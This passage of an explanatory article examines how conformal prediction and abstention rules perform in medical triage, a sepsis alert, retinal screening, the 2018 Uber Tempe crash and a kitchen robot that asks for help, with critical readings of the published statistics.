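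According to the abstract, false positives fell from 233 (45%) to 8 (5%), while the program left 14% of the exams unclassified. The first two percentages are shares of the scans called positive, so positive calls fell from about 518 to about 160, and true positives in the high-risk group also fell, from about 285 to about 150. The 14% figure is hard to trace, because the table for the larger collection lists 4.8% at the targets the text gives for it.

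### How many abnormal scans end up in the low-risk group

An NPV of 95% means that at most 5% of the low-risk scans are abnormal. It does not limit the share of all abnormal scans that are classified as low-risk, which was probably large in this study. At one setting in the tables, the program classified every scan in the larger collection. All of the high-risk scans and 9.9% of the low-risk ones were abnormal, so at least 9.9% of all the scans were abnormal.

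Suppose 10% of scans are actually abnormal. A program that called every scan low-risk would then have an NPV of 90%. Given 1,000 scans, 100 of them abnormal, the logistic version in the table would label about 48 uncertain, 37 high-risk and 915 low-risk. About 48 of the low-risk scans (5.3%) would be abnormal, which is nearly half of all the abnormal scans. This may be acceptable if a low-risk label only moves a scan down the reading queue. The article also suggests preparing low-risk patients for discharge, which would be much more dangerous.

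NPV also depends on how common abnormalities are. By the same reasoning, at least 21% of the scans in the smaller collection were abnormal. An increase in prevalence from 10% to 20% would by itself raise the abnormal share of the low-risk group from 5.3% to about 11%, close to the logistic version's 10.7% in the smaller collection. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, because radiology reports miss some of the abnormalities that the expert found. If so, the 95% NPV in the larger collection partly reflected agreement with flawed labels, and more of its low-risk patients were ill than the table shows.

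In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) limit the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. Their program chooses a prediction set and an action together, with a penalty for actions that would harm a severely ill patient. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the penalty reduced these errors from 4.68% to 0.54% of severe cases.

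They still could not guarantee an error rate below 1% on any of their three datasets. They tested a large family of policies and applied a Bonferroni correction, so even a policy with no errors would have needed 1,233 severe COVID-19 cases to pass, and they had 366. With only one candidate policy, it would have needed 459. For squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, they observed no errors in 42 cases, but the corrected upper bound was 21.6%. Without the correction it would have been 6.9%, still above the 5% limit they had set. The prediction sets for skin lesions also averaged 6.2 of the 8 possible diagnoses, so they would be more useful to a doctor for choosing an action than for identifying the disease.

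Errors can also concentrate among patients who receive a particular action. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) used a medical diagnosis task to test the cautious rule from Kiyani's 2025 work. The rule's coverage was too high for some actions and too low for others. A new version, designed to reach the target coverage within each action, did so for all of them, but with modestly lower average benefit.

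### StratCP: an error budget and sets for the rest

Conformal triage provides no further information about the uncertain group. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) describes StratCP, a method by Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik that also produces prediction sets for the deferred patients. StratCP uses the output of an existing network without retraining it.

The first stage selects patients for immediate action. It uses a method from *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those selected. For each new patient, the program counts the calibration cases where the network was wrong but at least as confident as it is for this patient. It adds one to this count and divides by the number of calibration cases plus one. The result is called a p-value, and a small one means that the network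 is seldom both wrong and this confident. With m new patients and a limit of α on the false discovery rate, the program finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m. It then selects the k patients with the smallest p-values.

For example, take 999 calibration cases, 100 new patients and an error limit of 5%. Selecting 40 patients requires the 40th smallest p-value to be at most 40 × 0.05/100 = 0.02. At most 19 wrong calibration cases can then have confidence equal to or higher than the 40th patient's. If about 400 calibration cases are that confident, 19 errors among them give an error rate just under 5%.

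The false discovery rate is an average over repeated batches, so a single batch can exceed the limit on errors. The procedure also compares patients within a batch, whereas emergency scans arrive one at a time. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) develops methods for that situation. They aim to control the chance of an error at each selection, given what came before.

The second stage needs its own calibration because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average. Suppose ordinary prediction sets have 95% coverage overall and 99% for the 60% of patients selected for action. Coverage for the other 40% is then only 89%. StratCP applies its selection rule to the calibration cases too, and calibrates the sets only on those it would have deferred.

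A set can contain the right diagnosis but also include unrelated ones, so that it suggests no sensible next test. To avoid this, the doctor can supply a graph that links related diagnoses, such as neighbouring grades of diabetic eye disease or brain tumours of the same World Health Organization grade. StratCP starts with the most probable diagnosis, then adds others based on their probability and how closely they relate to those already listed. It calibrates the cutoff for this reordered list, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

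The team tested StratCP on six tasks with two large pretrained networks, RETFound for retinal images and UNI for tissue slides. According to the project's code page, mims-harvard's *StratCP*, the tasks were grading diabetic eye disease, diagnosing glaucoma, distinguishing 39 eye conditions, detecting IDH gene mutations in brain tumours, distinguishing 30 tumour types and predicting survival. All used existing image collections.

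With a 5% error budget, the results for brain tumours support the objection by Mehrtens and colleagues. When the team acted on single-class sets from standard conformal prediction, 9.6% of the "IDH mutant" calls were wrong, compared with 4.6% with StratCP. For the 39 eye conditions, standard single-class sets stayed within the budget, with 4.0% errors among an average of 97.5 selected patients. StratCP selected 119.2 patients, with 4.8% errors. In the survival task, 95.4% of the patients StratCP selected as likely to live at least 18 months did so, compared with 77.7% when the team accepted the network's top answer. StratCP selected 36.6 patients on average, while another conformal method selected 2.1.

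Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that diagnosing from the stained slide alone would save about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 for each patient with a common type of glioblastoma. They put the annual saving in the United States at $12.5 million, which implies about 7,600 such patients. These figures are projections, since no laboratory in the study cancelled a test. A later abstract, also titled *Act or Defer*, extends the method to tasks based on health records, such as predicting length of stay and pancreatic cancer, and reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

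### Labelled cases from the place of use

Both methods assume exchangeability, so they need labelled cases from the hospital that will use them, and new labelled cases if its scanners or patients change. The head CT study used 3,000 labelled exams, and a hospital without a similar archive would have to pay radiologists to build one. Like marginal coverage, the error limits are averages and may not hold for a particular disease or group of patients.

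No published result shows either method guiding a patient's care. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran their method on stored scans, though they call the work the first "deployment" of such a technique in medicine. Their article was still a preprint when Li and Yu cited it in 2026. The StratCP article is under review and lists prospective trials as future work. Li and Yu propose starting with a silent trial, in which the program runs on current patients but doctors don't see its recommendations. This would measure errors and the number of referrals without risk to patients. Only a later supervised trial could show how often doctors override the program and whether patients do better, and it would also have to measure the work that deferred cases create for clinic staff.

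## A sepsis alert used in two emergency departments

Li and Yu's proposed sequence, a silent trial followed by supervised use, has a precedent at UC San Diego Health. COMPOSER, a neural network developed there, estimates every hour whether a patient is about to develop sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but nurses and doctors stop trusting an alert that is usually wrong. To reduce false alarms, COMPOSER's designers had it make no prediction for records unlike those it was trained on.

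### How the program detects an unfamiliar record

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a procedure that runs on each patient's record every hour:

1. The program takes the latest vital signs and laboratory results and gives less weight to old ones. The weight of a result that is t hours old is 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−a²t/24))), where the network learns a separate value of a for each measurement. With a = 1, a new result has a weight of 1 and a day-old result a weight of 0.54.
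2. A small network condenses the record into 40 numbers.
3. The program compares these numbers with two stored collections of earlier records, one septic and one non-septic. It measures each comparison by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The nonconformity score is the sum of these similarities with the sign reversed, so an unfamiliar record has a high score.
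4. For each collection, the program computes a p-value, the share of stored records that fit their own collection as badly as the new record does, or worse. If either p-value is above 0.05, the network goes on to estimate the risk of sepsis. If neither is, the program labels the record "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

Suppose each collection holds 1,000 records. If 20 septic and 35 non-septic records fit as badly as the new one, the p-values are 0.02 and 0.035, and the record is indeterminate. With 60 non-septic records instead of 35, the second p-value would be 0.06 and the patient would get a risk estimate.

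An ordinary conformal classifier would use the same two p-values to build a prediction set. COMPOSER uses them only to decide whether to make a prediction:

| Resembles septic records | Resembles non-septic records | Ordinary prediction set | COMPOSER's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | {sepsis} | risk score |
| no | yes | {no sepsis} | risk score |
| yes | yes | {sepsis, no sepsis} | risk score |
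| no | no | empty | "indeterminate" |

COMPOSER gives ambiguous cases a risk score, whereas the Stockholm system passes them to a human. COMPOSER withholds the risk score only when the prediction set would be empty. Its nonconformity score measures how closely a case resembles earlier records, so it is better suited to finding unfamiliar cases than a score based on class probabilities. But it still depends on the 40 numbers to which the network condenses each record, so COMPOSER can't detect anything unusual that the network lost in that step.

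The 5% cut-off doesn't guarantee an error rate. The stored records came from the training data, and the team chose ones with few missing values and small prediction errors, so new patients aren't exchangeable with them. If the septic collection had been a random sample of septic hours, at most about 5% of new septic hours would have failed both comparisons. The actual share was 6.5% to 13.9% across the six groups of patients in which the team tested the program.

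### Results on stored records

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units at UC San Diego and Emory University. They trained the program on about 93,000 of these patients, all from San Diego, and tested it on the rest. The program labelled roughly 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of the hours with sepsis as indeterminate.

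An hour without a prediction seldom caused the program to miss a septic patient altogether, because it ran again an hour later with any new measurements. In a typical test group, only 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours labelled indeterminate.

The team compared COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network at Emory and with a commercial alert from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, at San Diego. These are the false alarms per patient-hour:

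| Setting | Compared with | Comparison program | COMPOSER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, intensive care | Ordinary network | 0.296 | 0.043 | 85% |
| Emory, emergency | Ordinary network | 0.172 | 0.038 | 78% |
| San Diego, intensive care | Epic | 0.132 | 0.029 | 78% |
| San Diego, emergency | Epic | 0.050 | 0.047 | 6% |

The last row is the most relevant because it covers San Diego's emergency departments, where the hospital later introduced the alert. COMPOSER raised almost as many false alarms there as the Epic program, but it separated septic patients from others better, with an area under the curve of 0.94 against 0.88. Its median warning came 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic.

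The 85% reduction at Emory may be too high. The team's evaluation rules silence a program for six hours after each alarm, which limits it to about 0.17 alarms per hour on a long stay. The ordinary network's rate of 0.296 is well above this limit, so the team may not have applied the rule to it. The share of sepsis-free hours labeled septic fell from 33% with the ordinary network to 9.3% with the other program, a reduction of 72%.

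Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with the reduction in false alarms. But the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's way of discounting old measurements, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Running COMPOSER with and without the conformal step would have separated them.

### What changed after the alert went live

COMPOSER first ran silently while physicians reviewed its output and adjusted it. The alert went live on 7 December 2022 in two emergency departments, one at a specialist academic centre and one at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

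When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, a warning appeared with the main reasons for it. The nurse could respond that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that a doctor would be told immediately. The team set the threshold to detect 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier tests, only about 20% of alerts at that setting were correct.

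Nurses said they would notify a doctor for about 55% of alerts and closed about 6% without answering. There were 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, so alert fatigue was probably not a problem. The article doesn't report how often a doctor then changed the treatment.

To estimate what would have happened without the alert, Boussina and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from the earlier months. The model accounted for factors including season, patient numbers, age, other illnesses and COVID-19.

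| Outcome | Before the alert | Expected without it (95% interval) | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full recommended treatment | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Change in organ-damage score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 (3.58–3.83) | 3.56 |

Mortality fell by an estimated 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved in five months. Treatment compliance rose by 5.0 points (2.4 to 8.0), and the change in the organ-damage score was 4% smaller (1.1% to 7.1%). Admissions to intensive care did not fall significantly.

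### How much of this the alert explains

More than half of the estimated fall in mortality comes from the model's projection that deaths would have risen without the alert. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, and a simple comparison of the two groups gives a 95% interval from a rise of 1.1 points to a fall of 2.7. Some rise was plausible, because the alert ran from December to April and septic patients tend to do worse in winter. But the model's data included only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic.

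The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. A patient counted as septic only if doctors had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, and the alert encouraged doctors to do both. If it led them to treat milder infections they would otherwise have left alone, the count would have included more patients who were likely to survive, and mortality would have fallen even if the alert saved no lives.

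The number of septic patients did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. That is about 110 more over the five months than at the old rate. If all of those extra patients survived, mortality among the rest was 10.5%, about the same as before the alert. But winter infections could equally explain the increase, and the typical patient was no less ill than before, judging by the median organ-damage score at the onset of sepsis. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

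Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert works by getting patients antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, their model predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. This comparison is weak evidence that the alert speeds up treatment, because nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked most septic, and those patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

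The fall in mortality was significant only at the safety-net hospital, although compliance rose at both. Both departments received the alert on the same day, so neither could be a control for the other. Staff had also attended teaching sessions on the alert, which may have made them more watchful for sepsis. The team didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics, though most alerts were probably for these patients.

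Even a flawless trial of this design would have tested the network, conformal step, message and training together. If the alert did save lives, the conformal step may have contributed by keeping false alarms rare enough for nurses to take the alerts seriously. It may also have made no difference, or delayed some warnings. Boussina and colleagues don't report how many records were indeterminate during live use. A hospital could test the conformal step by randomly assigning patients to versions of the alert with and without it, then comparing false alarms, time to treatment and deaths.

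### Developments since the trial

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model that reads doctors' notes when COMPOSER's score is near the threshold. The model looks for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system therefore has more information for deciding whether to raise an alert in the ambiguous cases that the conformal step lets through.

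The team ran the combined system silently in the same two departments from May 2024. Among 754 visits in which the score passed 0.5 at least once, the share of correct alerts rose from 25% to 58%, while sensitivity stayed at 71%. The scoring rules make this result look better than it is, because the system could raise an alert if sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses, but the team counted a false alarm for a patient without sepsis only if sepsis ranked first. Since nurses didn't see the alerts, the study can't show an effect on patients.

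A multicentre study, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), used COMPOSER's score to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis, but it did not test the alert again. No randomised trial or independent replication of the 2024 result appears to have been published.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

When a program makes no prediction, the delay matters little if it can try again in an hour, but in Thailand a patient could lose a day's work. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Over eight months they visited 11 clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes. Before the program arrived, nurses sent the photographs to an eye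 specialist and often waited one to two weeks for a result.

The program did not use conformal prediction, but it rejected photographs below a fixed quality standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The program rejected more than a fifth of the images in the clinics that Beede and colleagues visited, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

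Patients whose photographs the program rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid leave. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when the program rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delay. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

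The rejection rate was close to the 22% of biopsies that the Stockholm system flagged, but a flagged biopsy doesn't require the patient to travel. In Thailand, the system rejected photographs as a technical precaution, and the rule was to refer those patients whether or not the eye was likely to be diseased.

The team changed that rule during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review rejected photographs together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This avoided some unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety without changing the program's accuracy. The program also let nurses identify disease on the spot and refer those patients sooner.

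These events involved an early version of the technology. In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the program screened 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and specialists checked every image. The program was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Of the patients, 31.5% received a referral, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unreadable photographs, so it doesn't show how many resulted from unreadable photographs alone.

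Google has since reported, in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, that its eye-screening tool has screened more than 200,000 patients around the world. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), three AI screening systems have clearance in the United States. Scotland introduced automated triage in 2011, but the other national and regional programmes the article describes have not widely integrated such tools.

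### What should follow a refusal

The Thai photographs and COMPOSER's indeterminate records suggest that different refusals need different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the input doesn't contain enough information for anyone to decide, as with a badly blurred photograph. A second reader is of little use here, and the clinic should take another photograph or do a different test. In the second, the input contains enough information, but the program was trained on too few similar cases, so an experienced doctor may well know the answer.

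COMPOSER may label a case indeterminate because the record lacks recent laboratory results or because the patient has an unusual combination of them. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest splitting indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the program could recommend further tests where they would help. de Jong and colleagues warn that current methods can't reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty in classification, but a hospital could count missing measurements without solving that general problem.

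The San Diego alert seems to have done neither. It appeared only for scores above the threshold, so nurses apparently saw no message for indeterminate patients, just as for low-risk ones. The triage methods for head scans and tissue slides send every uncertain case to a human, but here an uncertain case could go unnoticed unless the staff were already worried about the patient. A visible label might prevent this, but about a fifth of sepsis-free hours were indeterminate, so showing it every time could bring back the alert fatigue that the program was meant to reduce.

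### How rare field validation is

The results for biopsies, skin lesions, cervical smears and head scans all came from stored data, and even COMPOSER's conformal step has not been separately validated in the field. Boussina and colleagues note that most algorithms for predicting sepsis are never used in patient care. A program can also be widely used without having passed a field test. When researchers at the University of Michigan examined Epic's sepsis model at their own hospital, it performed much worse than the company had reported. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues report that in outside evaluations the model had a sensitivity of 33%, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

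De Jong and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, published before 2024, on uncertainty in machine learning for signals such as heart and brain recordings. The number of papers grew between 2018 and 2023, but they conclude that research is needed on how people and systems would interact with these models in a clinic. Evaluation is also limited in the wider market for medical AI. Stanford HAI's *Are medical AI devices evaluated appropriately* describes research that found many new devices had been tested in only one or two geographic locations.

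## The 2018 Tempe crash and the cost of a changing label

When the sepsis program withholds a prediction, it runs again an hour later, but a car has only a few seconds to deal with an object its software can't identify. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

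According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

### The last six seconds

The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It gave each object one label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The first three columns of the table come from the NTSB's record. The last two, calculated from the recorded speeds, give the distance left to the point of impact and the constant braking that would have stopped the car within that distance, ignoring the time brakes take to respond.

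| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 110 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 102 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 82 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 76 m | 2.6 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | 74 to 52 m | 2.7 to 3.9 m/s² |
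| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 48 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

For comparison, drivers typically brake at 2 or 3 m/s² for a red light. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the police estimated that the car itself could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

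The software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and assumed that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking from left to right towards the car's lane, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

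The software kept the label "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Even with a full second of the pedestrian's movement under one label, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The goal attached to that label apparently outweighed her sideways motion.

The label "other" meant that the software had not identified the object, yet it still made a firm prediction that the object wouldn't move. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software therefore planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

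The software then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. It did this whenever avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. Afterwards the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Here it couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

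Removing the one-second delay would not have stopped the car in time. Under the 5 m/s³ limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within that limit, it would still have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph. Braking as hard as the car physically could would have cut this to about 15 mph, assuming the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. The car had to start braking at least 2.2 seconds before impact to stop completely within the software's limits. The sensors had detected Herzberg 3.4 seconds before that deadline, but the software did not predict during that time that she would enter the car's lane.

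### Planning against several classes

A planner that works from a prediction set doesn't have to commit to one label. Suppose the set C is {vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian}. The planner can apply the cautious rule described earlier for doctors and choose the manoeuvre u with the smallest worst cost:

minimise over u: max { cost(u, y) : y in C }.

Here cost(u, y) is the cost if the object turns out to be class y and takes the most dangerous path open to that class. These are some invented costs for an object in the next lane, about four seconds ahead:

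| Manoeuvre | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow gently, ready to stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The planner would keep going if it received the single label "vehicle", but would slow gently if it received the set. Using the set would also make its behavior steadier, because the top class could alternate between vehicle and bicycle without changing the set or the paths the car prepares for.

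*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner of this kind for robots among stationary objects. The robot must reach a goal while keeping a different minimum distance from each kind of object, for example 1 metre from trees and 3 metres from cars. It divides its map into cells, and conformal prediction gives each cell a set of labels. If a cell's set is {tree, car}, the robot stays at least 3 metres away. If these distances leave no route to the goal, the robot explores and takes more measurements, which may shrink the sets enough to allow a route.

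The guarantee covers a whole mission, so calibration uses whole environments, and a 95% target needs at least 19 labelled ones. Each environment's nonconformity score is the largest error in any cell, at any time, on any path the robot might take. The team approximates this maximum with a limited number of paths. One badly misread cell can determine an environment's score, so the sets may be large. In the team's experiments, the planner completed more missions than planners that treated the map as correct. However, it assumes that objects don't move. To handle a person crossing a road, it would need a guaranteed region for her future path as well as a set of labels.

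### Whether a set would have changed the outcome

No experiment shows that prediction sets would have prevented Herzberg's death. A set built from the same classes and scores might have left out "pedestrian". The NTSB's account gives the labels but not their probabilities, so there is no way to check.

NTSB's account is also unclear about why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In one place, NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, but elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but wouldn't assign them the goal of crossing. If location lowered the score for "pedestrian", sets built on that score would have tended to leave out people crossing away from crosswalks. If only the goal was missing, a set could have contained "pedestrian" without the planner preparing for her to cross. Even without that goal, the software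 could have predicted a crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian.

Overconfident scores could have caused the same failure. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined driving data published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The most probable class changed during observation for 2.1% of road users and other tracked objects. In one case, the software labelled a pedestrian as a car while the person was beside the vehicle, waiting to cross. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the changes. Despite these errors, the software nearly always gave almost all the probability to one class.

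Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 calibration objects and gives each one's true class a probability of only 0.001. With a 95% target, the threshold comes from the correctly labelled objects. Sets then usually contain one class, and for objects like those 20, the car would get only a wrong class. With a 99% target, the threshold comes from the mislabelled objects. Each set then includes every class with a probability of at least 0.001, and the car would get a list too long to help.

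Ivanovic and colleagues also collected data in Tokyo, where pedestrians made up only 4.4% of the tracked objects, so sets with 95% average coverage could miss every one of them. Separate calibration for each class would prevent this, but a person pushing a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into either the pedestrian or the bicycle class. If annotators labelled such cases "bicycle" in the calibration data, the set {bicycle} would count as correct, and the planner could still plan for the object to follow its lane.

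Simpler changes might have been enough. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber then ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash. That version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version included other changes, so the result can't be credited to any one change.

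The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber's software switched it off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car would also have given her more time to move out of its way.

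The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

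### The cost of braking for every possibility

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because its software sometimes detected dangers that weren't there. Sudden braking or swerving in response can itself cause a crash. No mandatory federal safety standard covered automated driving systems, so Uber could decide for itself how to balance that risk against the risk of responding too late to a real danger.

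Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking contributed to any of these, but the risk of being rear-ended is a reason a company might worry about stopping suddenly in traffic.

Planning for every class in a set would produce more false alarms. Suppose a car passes 500 harmless objects an hour and 4% of their sets wrongly include "pedestrian". If the car slowed for each of these, it would slow needlessly 20 times an hour. With a higher coverage target, it would miss fewer pedestrians but slow needlessly more often. Under the cautious rule, the car would also respond to a 1% chance of a pedestrian the same way as to a 60% chance once "pedestrian" is in the set.

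Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, describe a similar problem with detected objects that may not exist. Planners that treat every detection alike make the car drive too cautiously. The planner they propose weighs possible manoeuvres by probability, so the car reacts smoothly to a doubtful object but can still avoid it if it proves real.

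The timing in Tempe suggests that such a response need not be drastic. Braking at 2 m/s² from the first label change, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have been just enough to stop the car in time. If the object had proved harmless after one second of braking, the car would have slowed by only about 4.5 mph. A car that waits until the danger is certain has to brake much harder, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

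After the crash, Uber removed action suppression and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 m/s³ to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in needless hard braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

### How current vehicles represent an uncertain class

Detection software usually computes a probability for each class but often passes only the most likely class to the next program. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, write that most automated vehicles don't capture the uncertainty in what they perceive, and that most programs for predicting movement ignore it. Their sources for the claim about vehicles date from 2019 and 2022, so it may not describe the newest commercial software.

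They compared two similar prediction programs, only one of which, HAICU, takes class probabilities as input. On the Tokyo data, HAICU's best three-second forecasts were off by 0.63 metres on average, and the other program's by 0.72 metres. In simulated driving with eight-second forecasts, HAICU scored 0.79 overall and the other program 0.55. A much simpler forecast, which assumes that everything keeps moving at its current speed and direction, scored 0.72. The simulator's data contained no class probabilities, so HAICU's advantage over the other program there isn't evidence that they help.

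The team also tested how changing the uncertainty in HAICU's forecasts affected the car's driving. Reducing the variance to a quarter raised the car's progress from 60% to 70% of an expert driver's, but the average time to a possible collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. This is the expected trade-off between progress and safety, although chance could explain both differences.

Conformal sets for road objects are still at the research stage. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), Timans, Straehle and colleagues first build a set of labels for each detected object, with 99% coverage in every class. They then use the set to choose the margin of error around the object's position, so the margin stays valid even if the top label is wrong. They note that the guarantee doesn't cover objects the software fails to detect. *Probabilistic Object Detection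 with Conformal Prediction* (2026) also combines label sets with position margins, and uses RAPS to keep the sets small.

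## A robot that asks for help when several actions remain possible

A robot in a kitchen can usually wait before acting, unlike the software in Tempe, which had only seconds to act on an uncertain label. When the robot's prediction set has several entries, it can therefore ask the person who gave the instruction for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system that does this. Its prediction sets contain actions instead of diagnoses or kinds of object.

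### One instruction in a kitchen

KnowNo plans with a large language model, a network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word. It handles each instruction as follows:

1. The model reads a text description of the objects in view, together with the instruction, and writes four different actions that the robot could take next.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and puts all five in random order under the letters A to E.
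3. The program asks the model which option is correct and records the probability that the model gives to each letter.
4. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold. The nonconformity score is one minus the probability, as in LAC.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

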